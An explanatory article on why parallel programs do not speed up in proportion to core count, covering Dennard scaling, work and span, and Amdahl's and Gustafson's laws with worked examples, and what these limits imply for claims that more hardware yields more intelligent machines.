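# Why parallel software does not speed up in proportion to the number of cores, and what this means for claims that more hardware brings more intelligence

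## Why computers gained cores, and how parallel speed is measured

Parallel computing uses several processing units at the same time on one computation. Almost every computer now has the hardware for it. A computer's main processor, the central processing unit (CPU), contains several cores, each of which carries out its own stream of instructions. A stream of instructions within a program is called a thread. A program written as a single thread uses one core at a time, however many the chip has, but one that splits its work into several threads can use several cores at once.

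A program rarely runs a hundred times faster on a hundred cores than on one. This matters for forecasts about artificial intelligence because many of them rely on hardware growth, which since the mid-2000s has come largely from adding more processing units that run in parallel.

### The end of rising clock speeds

A processor keeps time with a clock, an electrical signal that ticks billions of times a second (one gigahertz, or GHz, is a billion ticks per second). For decades, chipmakers raised the clock speed with each generation, so existing programs ran faster without being changed. The US National Research Council's report *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) estimated that clock speeds grew about a hundredfold per decade before 2004.

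Shrinking transistors made this possible. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out what happens when designers reduce every dimension of a transistor, and its voltage, by the same factor k. As the National Research Council explains, k was typically 1.4 from one generation to the next. About k² as many transistors then fit on the same chip, which is roughly twice as many, and each can switch k times as fast. The energy of one switching falls by a factor of k³, because it depends on the capacitance of the wiring (down by k) and on the square of the voltage (down by k²). Multiplying the three gives the power drawn by each square millimetre:

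k² transistors × k switchings per second × 1/k³ energy per switching = 1

A new generation of chips therefore had twice the transistors and 1.4 times the speed, and gave off no more heat than the old one. Engineers call this Dennard scaling.

Dennard's rule broke down because voltage stopped falling fast enough. A transistor switches on when its control voltage passes a threshold, and the supply voltage must stay well above it. If designers lower the threshold too, more current leaks through transistors that should be off. *Technologies and Computing Paradigms* (2022) dates the change to the 90-nanometre generation of chips, when leakage became too large to ignore. According to *Trends in Processor Architecture* (2018), supply voltage was falling by 15 percent instead of the 30 percent the rule called for. By the formula above, a 15 percent drop raises the power per square millimetre by about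 40 percent in a generation.

Heat soon limited how much power chips could use. The National Research Council puts the physical limit of air cooling at about 130 watts per processor, and even near that level a chip needs massive heat sinks and local fans. In 2004 Intel cancelled two planned processors, Tejas and Jayhawk. In *Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures*, Giasemis (2025) mentions the cancellations alongside the failure of Dennard scaling.

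The National Research Council estimated that single processors improved by a factor of only about 2 per decade after 2004. The estimate was partly a forecast, running to 2020, and later chips have roughly matched it. Processors ran at 3 GHz in 2008, and AMD, a maker of server processors, gives 5.15 GHz as the highest speed in its 2026 range. That is a gain of about 1.7 times in eighteen years, compared with about 4,000 times at the old rate.

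Designers had also made single cores faster without raising their clock speed, by having each core carry out several neighbouring instructions of a single thread at once. This technique, called instruction-level parallelism, was reaching its limits too. Ghose (2024) reports in *General-Purpose Multicore Architectures* that by the early 2000s it required a lot of extra hardware for small gains.

### Why makers added cores instead

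Transistors kept getting smaller and cheaper, which gave chipmakers more of them to use in each generation. They had no good way to use the extra transistors in a single core, so they put several simpler cores on a chip.

The case for using several slower cores rests on the rule that a chip's power is proportional to its clock speed times the square of its voltage. A slower clock allows a lower voltage, so a modest loss of speed saves a lot of power. If a designer cuts clock speed and voltage by 20 percent each, the core draws 0.8 × 0.8² of its former power, or about half. Two such cores draw about as much power as the original and together can carry out 1.6 times as many instructions per second.

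According to *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014), this saving requires the overhead of dividing the work to be small. A program with a single thread runs on just one of the two slower cores, so it takes 25 percent longer than before. Until 2004, a faster chip helped every program, whereas extra cores help only when there is work to divide among them. The National Research Council expected chips with many cores to run into the power limit again within a few years, once the cores' total power reached the most a chip can release as heat.

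### Core counts in 2026, and what a GPU "core" is

Server processors now have hundreds of cores. AMD's *World’s Best Server CPU Portfolio for the Agentic Era* lists up to 256 cores for the EPYC 9006 series, which the company launched in July 2026. The largest model of the previous generation has 192. Each core in the new series can run two threads at once, for a total of 512. xpu.pub's *AMD Scales Epyc 9006 “Venice” to 256 Cores* (2026) described the new processors as already shipping in July, but TechRadar's *AMD's Venice is the first 2nm x86 server chip* gave the fourth quarter as the target for the 256-core chip's availability.

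The chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI are GPUs (graphics processing units), originally designed to draw images. Their advertised core counts are far higher. NVIDIA, the leading maker, says the full version of its Blackwell Ultra chip has 160 "streaming multiprocessors", each with 128 "CUDA cores", for a total of 20,480 CUDA cores. For its newer Rubin chip, NVIDIA lists 224 streaming multiprocessors but gives no count of CUDA cores. In July 2026, NVIDIA said that systems built on Rubin were moving into full production.

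The figures 20,480 and 256 are not directly comparable, because a CUDA core is not a core by the definition given above. A CPU core has its own control logic, the circuitry that fetches instructions and decides which comes next, so it can run a different program from its neighbour. Bailey (2025), in *GPU 101*, a set of university lecture slides, calls CUDA cores pure compute units and points out that their control logic is in the multiprocessor around them.

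The difference shows up when a program has to choose between two sets of instructions. NVIDIA's *Programming Model*, part of the company's guide for programmers, explains that GPU threads run in groups of 32, and that all the threads in a group execute the same instruction simultaneously. If a condition holds for 16 of them and fails for the rest, the hardware runs one half while the other waits, then switches, so half of the arithmetic units are idle at any moment until both halves have finished. Thirty-two CPU cores could each follow their own branch at the same time. In exchange, a GPU has room for more arithmetic units because it uses less chip area than a CPU for control and for large stores of nearby data. This suits work that repeats one operation over large amounts of regular data, such as multiplying large grids of numbers in AI.

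The streaming multiprocessor is a better match for the CPU core, and *GPU Architecture* treats the two as roughly equivalent. Counted this way, the GPUs have 160 or 224 multiprocessors and the CPU has 256 cores. The comparison is still loose, because a multiprocessor does much more arithmetic at a time and a CPU core handles irregular work much better. NVIDIA itself uses "core" differently for the two kinds of chip, and its Vera server CPU, which AMD lists as a competitor, has 88 cores.

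### Latency, throughput, speedup and efficiency

Latency is the time one task takes, and throughput is the number of tasks finished per unit of time. Suppose ten unrelated programs each need an hour on one core. Ten cores finish ten programs an hour instead of one, so throughput is ten times higher, but latency is unchanged because each program still takes an hour.

Makers of many-core chips often quote throughput. AMD promotes its 256-core processor by the number of AI agents it can run. An agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task over many steps. AMD explains in footnotes that it estimates these numbers from the available threads, under a theoretical workload. This is reasonable for independent agents, as long as memory and other shared parts can handle the load, but it doesn't measure how soon any one agent will finish.

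The usual measure of how much faster a single program runs on several cores is speedup, the running time on one core divided by the running time on p cores. Efficiency is speedup divided by p, and an efficiency of 1 means perfect scaling. A program that takes 100 minutes on one core and 5 minutes on 40 cores has a speedup of 20 and an efficiency of 0.5, so half of the 40 cores' capacity was idle or spent on something other than the original work.

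A published speedup depends on which one-core time is used as the baseline. Ghose holds that this time should come from the best sequential program available. A parallel program running on one core is usually slower because it still contains the extra code for managing threads, so using its time as the baseline gives a higher speedup. Efficiency can also come out slightly above 1 even with a fair baseline, because once one thread has brought data into fast memory that the cores share, a second thread can use the data without the wait.

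### Work and span

Speedup is measured on a particular machine. Work and span are properties of the computation itself, and they limit how much any machine can speed it up. Work is the total number of steps, which is also the running time on one core if every step takes the same time. Span is the number of steps in the longest chain that must run in order, which is the running time with unlimited cores.

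The obvious way to add eight numbers is to keep a running total, adding the second number to the first, the third to the result, and so on. This takes 7 additions, so the work is 7. Each addition has to wait for the one before it, so the span is also 7, and extra cores don't make the calculation any faster.

The numbers can instead be added in pairs. In the first round, four additions run at once and leave four subtotals. In the second, two additions leave two subtotals, and in the third, a single addition gives the answer. The work is still 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 additions, but the span is only 3 rounds. Only the order of the steps has changed, so span depends on the method, not the problem. Much of the skill in parallel programming lies in finding a method with a shorter span. In quicksort, a standard way of sorting a list, the choice of method for one step makes a large difference to the span.

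Work and span each set a minimum for the running time on p cores:

- Time is at least work/p. In one time step p cores can carry out at most p steps of the computation.
- Time is at least the span. No number of cores can start a step before the result it depends on exists.

Amdahl's law expresses a closely related ceiling in terms of the share of a program that cannot be divided.

These are lower limits, and a computation might in principle do much worse than both. In 1974 Richard Brent published an upper limit which shows that it need not:

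time ≤ work/p + span

We can prove the bound by having the cores finish each round before they begin the next. In each time step, either all p cores are busy or some are idle. A step with all cores busy completes p units of work, so there are at most work/p such steps. A step with idle cores occurs only at the end of a round, when fewer than p operations remain. That happens at most once per round, and the number of rounds is the span, so the total number of steps is at most work/p + span.

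For the eight numbers, added in pairs, the figures are these:

| Cores (p) | Work/p | Span | Actual time steps | Brent's upper bound | Speedup | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 3 | 7 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 3 | 4 | 6.5 | 1.75 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 1.75 | 3 | 3 | 4.75 | 2.33 | 0.58 |
| 8 | 0.88 | 3 | 3 | 3.88 | 2.33 | 0.29 |

Going from four cores to eight doesn't reduce the running time, because with four cores it already equals the span. The maximum speedup with any number of cores is the work divided by the span, which here is 7/3.

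Larger problems often allow more speedup. Adding a million numbers in pairs takes 999,999 additions but only 20 rounds, so the speedup can be at most about 50,000. By Brent's bound, the sum takes at most about 10,020 steps on 100 cores, an efficiency above 0.99. On 100,000 cores it takes between 20 steps (the span) and 30 (Brent's bound), so efficiency is between 0.33 and 0.5 and at least half of the machine's capacity goes unused.

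All of this arithmetic counts every step equally, wherever it happens. Real cores also spend time moving data and synchronising, which is making threads wait for one another so that shared data stay correct. In the pairwise sum, every round after the first needs subtotals that other cores may have produced. Work and span leave out this extra time, so a real program may run more slowly than Brent's formula allows.

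### Faster programs and more intelligent machines

The claim that more hardware will by itself make machines more intelligent depends partly on whether more cores make a program faster. Work, span and overheads determine whether they do, and anyone can check this for a given program by timing it on different numbers of cores.

Finishing a computation sooner does not by itself make a machine more intelligent. Eight numbers have the same total whether they are added in three rounds or seven. Extra speed can raise a machine's ability only if the machine uses it to do more computation, such as examining more chess moves before its time runs out or training a larger AI model in the same month. How much the moves or the model improve depends on the method and has to be tested. A poor speedup does not rule out such gains, because a hundred cores that cannot finish one program any sooner can still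 run a hundred programs at once.

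## The view that the sequential part sets a ceiling: Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law gives the largest speedup a program can reach when some of its steps cannot be divided among cores. It is named after Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, who argued in 1967 for improving single processors instead of joining many together. The law is the main argument for doubting that more cores will make programs much faster, and it holds even for ideal hardware.

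### The formula

The derivation in Dive into Systems' *Parallel Performance Basics*, part of an online textbook, starts by splitting a program's one-core running time T into two parts. The sequential fraction, s, is the share of T spent on steps that only one core can carry out. Those steps take s × T however many cores the machine has. The remainder takes (1 − s) × T on one core and, at best, (1 − s) × T/n on n cores. Dividing the one-core time by the n-core time cancels T:

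speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

As n grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the speedup approaches 1/s. If a program takes 100 minutes on one core and 5 of those minutes are sequential, s is 5 percent and the ceiling is 20.

| Cores | Running time (minutes) | Speedup | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 16 | 10.9 | 9.1 | 0.57 |
| 64 | 6.5 | 15.4 | 0.24 |
| 256 | 5.4 | 18.6 | 0.07 |
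| 1,024 | 5.1 | 19.6 | 0.02 |
| Unlimited | 5 | 20 | 0 |

Going from 256 cores to 1,024 saves about 17 seconds. Halving the five sequential minutes instead would cut the 256-core time from 5.4 minutes to 2.9.

The formula already describes the ideal case, in which cores never wait for data and the divisible part splits evenly, so better connections between cores cannot raise the ceiling. Only a faster core or a changed program can raise it. A larger machine also needs a smaller sequential fraction to stay efficient. For an efficiency of at least 0.5, s can be at most 1/(n − 1), which is 6.7 percent on 16 cores, 0.4 percent on 256 and 0.1 percent on 1,024.

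A forecast that multiplies the number of cores by the speed of each therefore overestimates how quickly any one program will finish, though it may still be right about throughput.

### Amdahl's 1967 argument

Amdahl (1967) gave no equations, and the formula is a later restatement of his argument. He started from statistics on the instructions that computers of the time executed. About 40 percent were for what he called data management housekeeping, and that share had barely changed in ten years. He thought a machine dedicated to one purpose might halve the share but was highly unlikely to cut it to a third.

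Housekeeping seemed to Amdahl to be sequential by nature. He estimated that it would limit speed to five to seven times the sequential rate, even if a separate processor did it. The formula gives a ceiling of 5 if housekeeping takes 20 percent of the running time, and about 7 if it takes 14 percent. He concluded that effort spent on parallel processing is wasted unless sequential processing improves by nearly as much.

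He also expected trouble with the rest of the work. Some designers wanted to arrange processors in a regular grid, each handling one region of a physical problem. Real problems have irregular boundaries and uneven interiors, and Amdahl estimated that these irregularities would slow such machines by a factor of roughly three to ten. He thought that in a typical program, 25 percent of the operations would be housekeeping and another 10 percent would have to run in order. With s at 35 percent, the modern formula gives a speedup of only 2.7 on 32 processors.

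Amdahl also made a separate argument about cost. Data from the period fitted Grosch's law, that a computer's performance rises with the square of its price, so doubling the hardware in one processor should give four times the performance. He calculated that two processors sharing a memory would need 2.2 times the hardware and deliver only 1.8 times the performance. This argument no longer holds, and designers now work with Pollack's rule, that a core's performance rises only with the square root of its chip area. Doubling a core's area therefore makes it about 1.4 times as fast.

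The 40 percent figure has not lasted as a general estimate either. In *Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling* (2011), Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues fitted curves based on Amdahl's law to published speedups for PARSEC, a set of twelve parallel test programs. The divisible share ranged from 75 percent to 99.99 percent, which limits the speedup to between 4 and 10,000 times, depending on the program. PARSEC's makers chose highly parallel programs, so ordinary software may well do worse. The law gives a useful number only after someone has measured s for the particular program.

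### Recovering the sequential fraction from a measurement

Programmers can estimate s without inspecting the code, by timing the program and running Amdahl's formula backwards. Alan Karp and Horace Flatt proposed this in 1990 in *Measuring parallel processor performance*. They illustrated it with results from Linpack, a standard test of computing speed, and from winners of the Gordon Bell Award, a prize for parallel computing. For a measured speedup S on n cores, the Karp–Flatt measure is:

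e = (1/S − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)

In the 16-core row of the table, S is 9.14, so 1/S is 0.1094. Subtracting 1/n, which is 0.0625, leaves 0.0469. Dividing that by 1 − 1/n, which is 0.9375, gives 0.05, the 5 percent that went into the formula.

On a real machine, e also includes the time cores spend coordinating, so it is usually higher than the true sequential fraction. Measuring e on different numbers of cores helps to separate the two. If Amdahl's law described the program perfectly, e would stay the same. According to lecture slides from the Hasso Plattner Institute, a German computer science school, an e that rises with n is a sign of overhead.

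Suppose the program above reached a speedup of only 12 on 64 cores, instead of the predicted 15.4. Its e would rise from 5 percent to 6.9 percent. The sequential steps have not changed, so the increase must come from something that grows with the number of cores, such as waiting, moving data or an uneven division of the work.

### One fast core and many small ones

Amdahl's formula treats all cores as identical, but a chip designer can choose their sizes. *Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era* (Hill and Marty, 2008) examines how best to divide a chip with room for n small cores. It follows Pollack's rule in assuming that a core built from the resources of r small cores runs √r times as fast as one small core.

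One of their designs has a single large core and n − r small ones. The large core runs the sequential part alone, at speed √r. All the cores then share the divisible part, at a combined speed of √r + n − r. Measured against one small core:

speedup = 1 / (s/√r + (1 − s)/(√r + n − r))

Suppose a chip has room for 256 small cores and a program has s at 5 percent. A large core built from the resources of 64 small ones runs 8 times as fast as one of them and leaves room for 192 small cores. The speedup is 1/(0.05/8 + 0.95/200), or about 91.

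| Design | Speedup over one small core |
|---|---|
| 256 small cores | 18.6 |
| 16 medium cores, each 4 times as fast | 36.6 |
| 1 large core, 8 times as fast, and 192 small cores | 90.9 |

The speedup of 91 exceeds the ceiling of 20 because the sequential steps run on a core 8 times as fast as the small core used as the baseline. The whole chip is only 11 times as fast as the large core alone. The results therefore support Amdahl's advice to keep improving sequential speed, although they also favor using many cores. The figure of 91 is an upper limit because the model assumes that software can spread the divisible work perfectly over cores of different speeds.

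Nine years later, Hill and Marty (2017), in *Retrospective on Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era*, compared their models with the chips that companies had built. Phone chips did combine large and small cores, though mainly to save power when demand was low. An AMD chip with four CPU cores and 512 GPU cores was a closer match. Server processors had gone from 2 cores to 28 in about a decade, but the MacBook Pro laptop had only gone from two in 2006 to four in 2017. Hill and Marty said they had underestimated the effect of the end of Dennard scaling, after which each additional active transistor increased power use. Marty, who had met Amdahl shortly after the 2008 article came out, reported that Amdahl was not pleased with the turn to multicore chips.

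### Dark silicon and specialised circuits

Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues considered the limits of power and parallelism together in a 2011 forecast. They combined projections for future transistors, data on the speed and power of 152 existing processors, and a version of Amdahl's law fitted to the PARSEC programs. They then searched for the best chip design in each of the next five generations, keeping the total area of the cores fixed and their power at 125 watts.

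They predicted that designers would have to leave 21 percent of the core area switched off at the 22-nanometre generation, and more than half at 8 nanometres. Engineers call the unused part dark silicon. If performance had doubled in every generation, chips in 2024 would have been 32 times as fast as those of 2008. The forecast was 7.9 times on average under the industry's optimistic projections for transistors, and 3.5 times under more cautious ones.

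To see which limit mattered more, the team relaxed one at a time and found that neither change was enough on its own. When 99 percent of each program could run in parallel but power was still fixed, most programs reached a speedup of only about 15. With the power budget raised as high as 500 watts and the programs unchanged, eight of the twelve sped up no more than tenfold.

The forecast applied to general-purpose programs on a fixed power budget. For ray tracing, a highly parallel method of drawing images, the same model gave a recommended count of 4,864 cores at 8 nanometres, with only 8 percent of the area dark. The team also noted that the power of real GPUs was slowly rising. Server processors with 256 cores, on sale in 2026, do not refute the forecast, because independent tasks can keep all their cores busy. The slow growth of laptop core counts up to 2017 fits the forecast. In slides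 from 2020, the computer scientist John Hennessy dated the multicore era to 2005–2017. He reasoned that energy use rises with the number of active cores, so performance has to rise with it, which Amdahl's law makes highly unlikely.

Chipmakers also put accelerators in the chip area that they could not keep switched on. Each accelerator is a circuit that does one kind of task efficiently and draws power only when needed. A modern chip may contain several tens of them, according to *Sustainable Hardware Specialization* (Dangi, Bandara and colleagues, 2024). The paper also covers the environmental harm of manufacturing so much rarely used circuitry, which can outweigh the benefit of the energy it saves.

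Hennessy and Patterson's *A New Golden Age for Computer Architecture* presents hardware designed for particular fields as one of the main ways forward. In another talk, Hennessy gave three reasons, all of which apply to AI chips: a specialised chip needs less control circuitry, makes better use of memory bandwidth (the amount of data a chip can move to and from its memory per second) and can calculate with shorter, less precise numbers.

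Accelerators have sped up the tasks they cover, but Amdahl's law applies to them too, with the accelerator's speedup in place of the number of cores. If an accelerator does matrix multiplication 100 times as fast, and a program spends 90 percent of its time on that, the whole program runs 9.2 times as fast. The other 10 percent of the work then takes up more than nine-tenths of the new running time. According to a post on the blog of SIGARCH, a professional society for computer architects, accelerators that gain their speed from many parallel units will run into the same power limit as multicore chips.

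### How far the assumptions hold

Amdahl's law follows from arithmetic, so it holds for any program that meets its conditions. People dispute how often real programs meet them. One condition is that the size of the problem stays fixed. John Gustafson objected in 1988 that people with larger machines run larger problems, which can reduce the sequential share.

The formula also assumes that the program keeps the same algorithm. Adding eight numbers is entirely sequential if the program keeps a running total, but not if it adds them in pairs. A high measured s therefore shows that a particular program will not scale, but a different program for the same problem might. Amdahl's own figures have this weakness, because he inferred from the programs of his time that housekeeping was sequential.

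Amdahl's law overestimates speedup because it leaves out the time processors spend coordinating. A lecture from Colorado State University (2019) adds this time to the running time as a separate term, which may grow with the number of processors. If it grows fast enough, speedup peaks and then falls as processors are added, whereas under Amdahl's law it never falls. The ceiling of 1/s is therefore a safe upper limit for a fixed program on identical cores, but a poor prediction of the speedup the program will reach.

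### A 2026 revision for mixed hardware

Lu (2026), in *Modernizing Amdahl's Law*, argues that counting identical processors no longer describes modern chips, which mix programmable and specialised units. Lu asks instead what share of a chip designers should give to specialised circuits.

The model divides the workload by whether more computing still improves the result. In the "value-scalable" share, v, it does. An AI model that gives better answers when it computes for longer is an example. In the remaining share, 1 − v, extra computing adds little. Specialised circuits are R times as efficient as programmable ones but can work only on that remaining share. Compared with a fully programmable chip, the running time is:

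time = (1 − v)/(1 + (R − 1)x) + v/(1 − x)

Giving more of the chip to specialised circuits makes the first term smaller and the second larger. When R is 10 and v is 0.5, specialising one-sixth of the chip is best and cuts the running time by 20 percent. The best share falls as v rises, and reaches zero when v equals 1 − 1/R. A specialised circuit must therefore be more than 10 times as efficient to be worth any space when 90 percent of the work is value-scalable, and more than 20 times as efficient when 95 percent is.

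Lu uses the result to explain why GPUs and AI chips have become more programmable. Google's TPU, an early AI chip, was built for the matrix arithmetic that many AI models share, so it remained useful as the models changed.

The conclusion depends heavily on what counts as specialised. A TPU is a specialised chip in the ordinary sense, and it speeds up exactly the work that Lu calls value-scalable. Lu can fit it into the model only by treating it as broadly programmable. The threshold therefore counts against circuits tied to one narrow function, but only weakly against AI chips in general. *Characterizing Performance Tradeoffs in Heterogeneous GPU-Wafer-Scale Accelerator Systems* (2026) describes a continuing move towards specialised AI hardware as workloads become more diverse. Its examples include processors made from an entire silicon wafer, which Amazon's cloud business and the chipmaker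 Cerebras plan to combine with Amazon's AI chips.

Lu's model does not remove Amdahl's ceiling. The term v/(1 − x) assumes that doubling the programmable hardware always halves the time for the value-scalable work, so it leaves out any steps in that work that must run in order. The model also assumes that more computing improves the result. Lu bases this on AI scaling laws, which are measured relationships between the computing used for an AI model and its quality, and offers no new test of them.

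## The view that larger machines serve larger problems: Gustafson's reply

Gustafson's law gives the speedup of a parallel program when the problem grows with the number of cores. John Gustafson, a computer scientist at Sandia National Laboratories, published it in 1988 as a reply to Amdahl's law, together with results from a machine with 1,024 processors.

Amdahl's limit applies to a program that does the same work on every machine. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, objected that people hardly ever use parallel computers this way outside academic research. They decide how long they are willing to wait and then run the largest problem that finishes in that time. An engineer with a more powerful machine chooses a finer grid or simulates more steps. Gustafson therefore held the running time constant instead of the problem size.

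He also reported that, to a first approximation, only the divisible part of a program grows with the problem. Loading the program and reading its input take about as long for a large grid as for a small one.

### Scaled speedup

Let s′ be the share of the running time that a program spends on sequential steps when it runs on n cores. Amdahl's s is the share that the same steps take up on one core. If the parallel run takes one unit of time, the sequential steps take s′ and the divisible work takes 1 − s′. A single core would need just as long for the sequential steps, but n times as long for the rest. Its total time is s′ + (1 − s′)n, and since the parallel run took one unit, that is also the speedup:

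scaled speedup = s′ + (1 − s′)n = n − s′(n − 1)

The earlier program needs 100 minutes on one core, 5 of them sequential. If its user runs it on 256 cores with 256 times as much divisible work, the run still takes 100 minutes, so s′ is 5 percent. One core would need 5 + 95 × 256 = 24,325 minutes for the larger job, or about 17 days. The scaled speedup is 243, compared with 18.6 for the original job.

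| Cores | Speedup, same problem | Speedup, larger problem | Sequential share of the larger job on one core |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 9.1 | 15.3 | 0.33% |
| 64 | 15.4 | 60.9 | 0.08% |
| 256 | 18.6 | 243 | 0.02% |
| 1,024 | 19.6 | 973 | 0.005% |

Fixed-size scaling, or strong scaling, means adding cores to finish the same problem sooner. Scaled-size scaling, or weak scaling, means adding cores to solve a larger problem in the same time.

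### The Sandia experiments

In 1986 Alan Karp offered $100 to anyone who could make a practical program run more than 200 times as fast on a parallel machine as on one processor. Denning (1988) points out in *Speeding Up Parallel Processing* that a speedup limit of 200 corresponds to a sequential fraction of half a percent. Gustafson and two colleagues won the money with three programs that simulated waves passing an obstacle, an unstable gas flow and a bending beam.

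Gustafson, Montry and Benner (1988), in *Development of Parallel Methods for a 1024-Processor Hypercube*, measured each program in both ways:

| Program | Speedup, same problem | Speedup, larger problem | s′ | s for the larger job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waves | 637 | 1,020 | 0.34% | 0.0003% |
| Gas flow | 519 | 1,009 | 1.3% | 0.001% |
| Beam | 502 | 1,019 | 0.5% | 0.0005% |

For the fixed-size wave test, the team spread a grid of 192 by 192 points over all the processors, so each had a patch of only 6 by 6. The running time fell from 12,780 seconds to 20.0, compared with an ideal of 12.5. Of the extra 7.5 seconds, starting many very short loops took 4.2, communication between processors took 2.6, and loading the program and handling input and output took 0.7. In the scaled test, each processor had its own patch of 192 by 192 points, and these overheads almost disappeared.

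The scaled speedups are partly calculated rather than measured. The large wave problem needed 340 megabytes of memory and each processor had half a megabyte, so the team could not run it on one processor for comparison. They calculated that one processor would have taken about five months, based on how much of the parallel run time was overhead.

The fixed-size results don't depend on that calculation, and they already far exceeded Karp's target. They imply sequential fractions of 0.06 to 0.1 percent, whereas many people expected several percent in a practical program. Careful programming accounts for much of the difference. The team cut the message exchanges in each step of the gas program from over 400 to 48. They also had processors pass copies of a program to one another, which loaded all 1,024 processors 83 times as fast as sending a copy to each in turn. So some of the sequential work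 that had looked unavoidable came from how people had written the software.

### Why the two laws agree

Newspapers reported that the Sandia team had disproved Amdahl's law. Denning rejected the claim at the time, explaining that both kinds of speedup follow from the law under different assumptions about problem size.

The 256-core example shows why. Its sequential steps take 5 minutes out of 100 on the parallel machine, so s′ is 5 percent. On one core they would take 5 minutes out of 24,325, so s is about 0.02 percent. Putting that value into Amdahl's formula gives

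1 / (0.0002055 + 0.9997945/256) = 243

which is the same answer as Gustafson's. Lu makes the same conversion in general form, writing Gustafson's law as Amdahl's with a divisible share that rises with the number of processors.

Shi (1996), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law*, blames years of argument on people treating s and s′ as the same number, and finds this mistake in Gustafson's article. Gustafson gave sequential fractions of 0.4 to 0.8 percent for the Sandia programs and asked how they could run 1,000 times faster when Amdahl's law allowed only 100 or 200. But those percentages were shares of the parallel running time. As shares of the one-core time, they are about a thousand times smaller, and Amdahl's formula then gives speedups of 1,016 to 1,020.

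Amdahl asked how much sooner a given job will finish on a larger machine, while Gustafson asked how much more work that machine can do in the time available. They also differed on a factual question, whether the sequential part stays the same size as the problem grows. If it grows in proportion to the problem, the sequential fraction s never falls and Amdahl's limit on speedup does not change.

### When memory sets the size of the problem

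Memory can limit the size of a problem before time does. Sun and Ni (1992), in *Scalable Problems and Memory-Bounded Speedup*, assume that each processor brings its own memory and that users fill all of it. If G is the factor by which the divisible work grows when there is n times as much memory, then

speedup = (s + (1 − s)G) / (s + (1 − s)G/n)

where s is the sequential fraction of the original problem. Setting G to 1 keeps the problem the same and gives Amdahl's law. Setting G to n gives Gustafson's.

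In many calculations, the work grows faster than the memory needed. Sun and Lu give the example of matrix multiplication in *The Memory-Bounded Speedup Model and Its Impacts in Computing*. Multiplying two square grids of numbers with k rows each requires storing 3k² numbers and carrying out 2k³ operations. With 16 times the memory, k can be 4 times as large, which makes the work 64 times as large. If the serial fraction s is 10 percent, the speedup on 16 processors is 15.6, compared with 14.5 under Gustafson's law and 6.4 under Amdahl's.

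A user who enlarges the problem to fill the memory gets a higher speedup and excellent efficiency, but waits longer for the answer. By the same formula, the enlarged job takes 3.7 times as long on 16 processors as the original took on one.

### How fast the problem has to grow

Gustafson's law leaves out the time that processors spend communicating, which usually increases with their number. A larger problem can make up for this lost time, but some programs need a much larger one than others. Grama, Gupta and Kumar (1993), in *Isoefficiency*, measure this difference by how fast the work must grow to keep efficiency constant as processors are added.

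Efficiency is W/(W + overhead), where W is the useful work and the overhead is the total time that all the processors together spend on anything else. To hold efficiency at 0.8, W must always be four times the overhead. In their example, p processors add up a list of numbers with an overhead of 2p log₂ p steps, so the list must contain 8p log₂ p numbers. That is 64 numbers on 4 processors, 192 on 8 and 512 on 16, so going from 4 processors to 16 requires eight times as many numbers.

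How fast the work must grow depends on the program as well as the problem. Multiplying a grid of numbers by a single column is a common step in scientific computing. When p processors share this step, the work must grow as p² if each takes a set of complete rows, but only as p(log p)² if each takes a square block. Going from 16 processors to 256 therefore requires 256 times the work with rows, but 64 times with blocks.

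A fast-growing problem may also outgrow the available memory. The lecture slides *Parallel quicksort algorithms with isoefficiency analysis* divide the memory that the problem needs by the number of processors, p. When the grid is split into rows, it needs memory proportional to p², so each processor needs memory proportional to p. Sooner or later the processors won't have enough, and efficiency will fall. Grama and colleagues note that for some programs, no rate of growth keeps efficiency constant.

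### Where larger problems are useful

Weather forecasting fits Gustafson's argument well. Sun and Lu observe that a forecaster with a more powerful computer may prefer to add detail to the evening forecast rather than issue it earlier. Searching a larger collection of documents is similar, because each core can search its own share.

Serving more users is easier still, since their tasks are independent. Processor makers test this separately from the speed of a single program. *SPEC CPU* (Madhav, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest version of a standard set of processor tests. The SPECspeed tests time individual programs, many of which use several threads, while the SPECrate tests run many copies of a program at once to measure throughput. Each SPECrate copy has its own 2 gigabytes of memory, so the total work and memory grow with the number of copies.

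A larger problem doesn't always give a proportionally better answer. Denning gives the case of a method that needs n² operations for a problem of size n: doubling the size takes four times as many processors. Accuracy can improve even more slowly. Baumgarten (2026), in *How Numerical Errors Scale with Hardware*, combines the laws of parallel speedup with formulas for how error falls as computing increases. One example is estimating an average from random samples, where the error falls with the square root of the number of samples. For a fixed running time on n processors, the estimated limit on the error is

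error ≤ (s + (1 − s)/√n) × error on one processor

With s at 5 percent, 100 processors reduce the error to 14.5 percent of its original value, and 10,000 reduce it to 6 percent. It never falls below 5 percent unless the program runs longer. The formula assumes that error shrinks in step with running time. Tests of a few methods match this assumption, but Baumgarten only conjectures that it holds for others.

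Scaled speedup counts the work a machine does, so it can't show how much the result improves or whether the machine becomes more intelligent.

### Fixed tasks and growing chains

Gustafson's reply doesn't help someone who needs a particular answer sooner. *The Role of Interfacial Tension in Direct Numerical Simulations of Drop-Film Interaction* (2026) tests a fluid simulation with about 134 million cells on up to 256 chips, each combining a CPU with a GPU. The simulation sped up well on up to 4 chips, but adding chips beyond 16 made almost no difference. A finer grid would have given the extra chips more work, but it would not have produced the original result any earlier.

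The other difficulty is that a larger problem often has a longer span, the chain of steps that must run in order. A simulation calculates each moment from the one before, and a finer grid usually needs shorter steps in time. In the large wave problem in the Sandia tests, the grid was 32 times finer in each direction, so each step covered 1/32 as much time. Gustafson and colleagues kept the number of steps constant, so the larger run simulated a much shorter stretch of the wave's motion. The original beam problem took four and a half hours on one processor. The enlarged one needed more than a week on 1,024 processors, because the method had to repeat its calculation many more times to reach an answer. One processor would have taken about 20 years, so the speedup was real, but the user would not have had the larger answer in the same time as the original one.

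Gaussian elimination has a similar chain, because it solves a set of n equations by removing one unknown after another. Grama and colleagues calculate that the work grows as n³ but that at most about n² processors can be busy at once. Keeping 100 times as many processors busy requires 10 times as many equations, which makes the chain 10 times as long.

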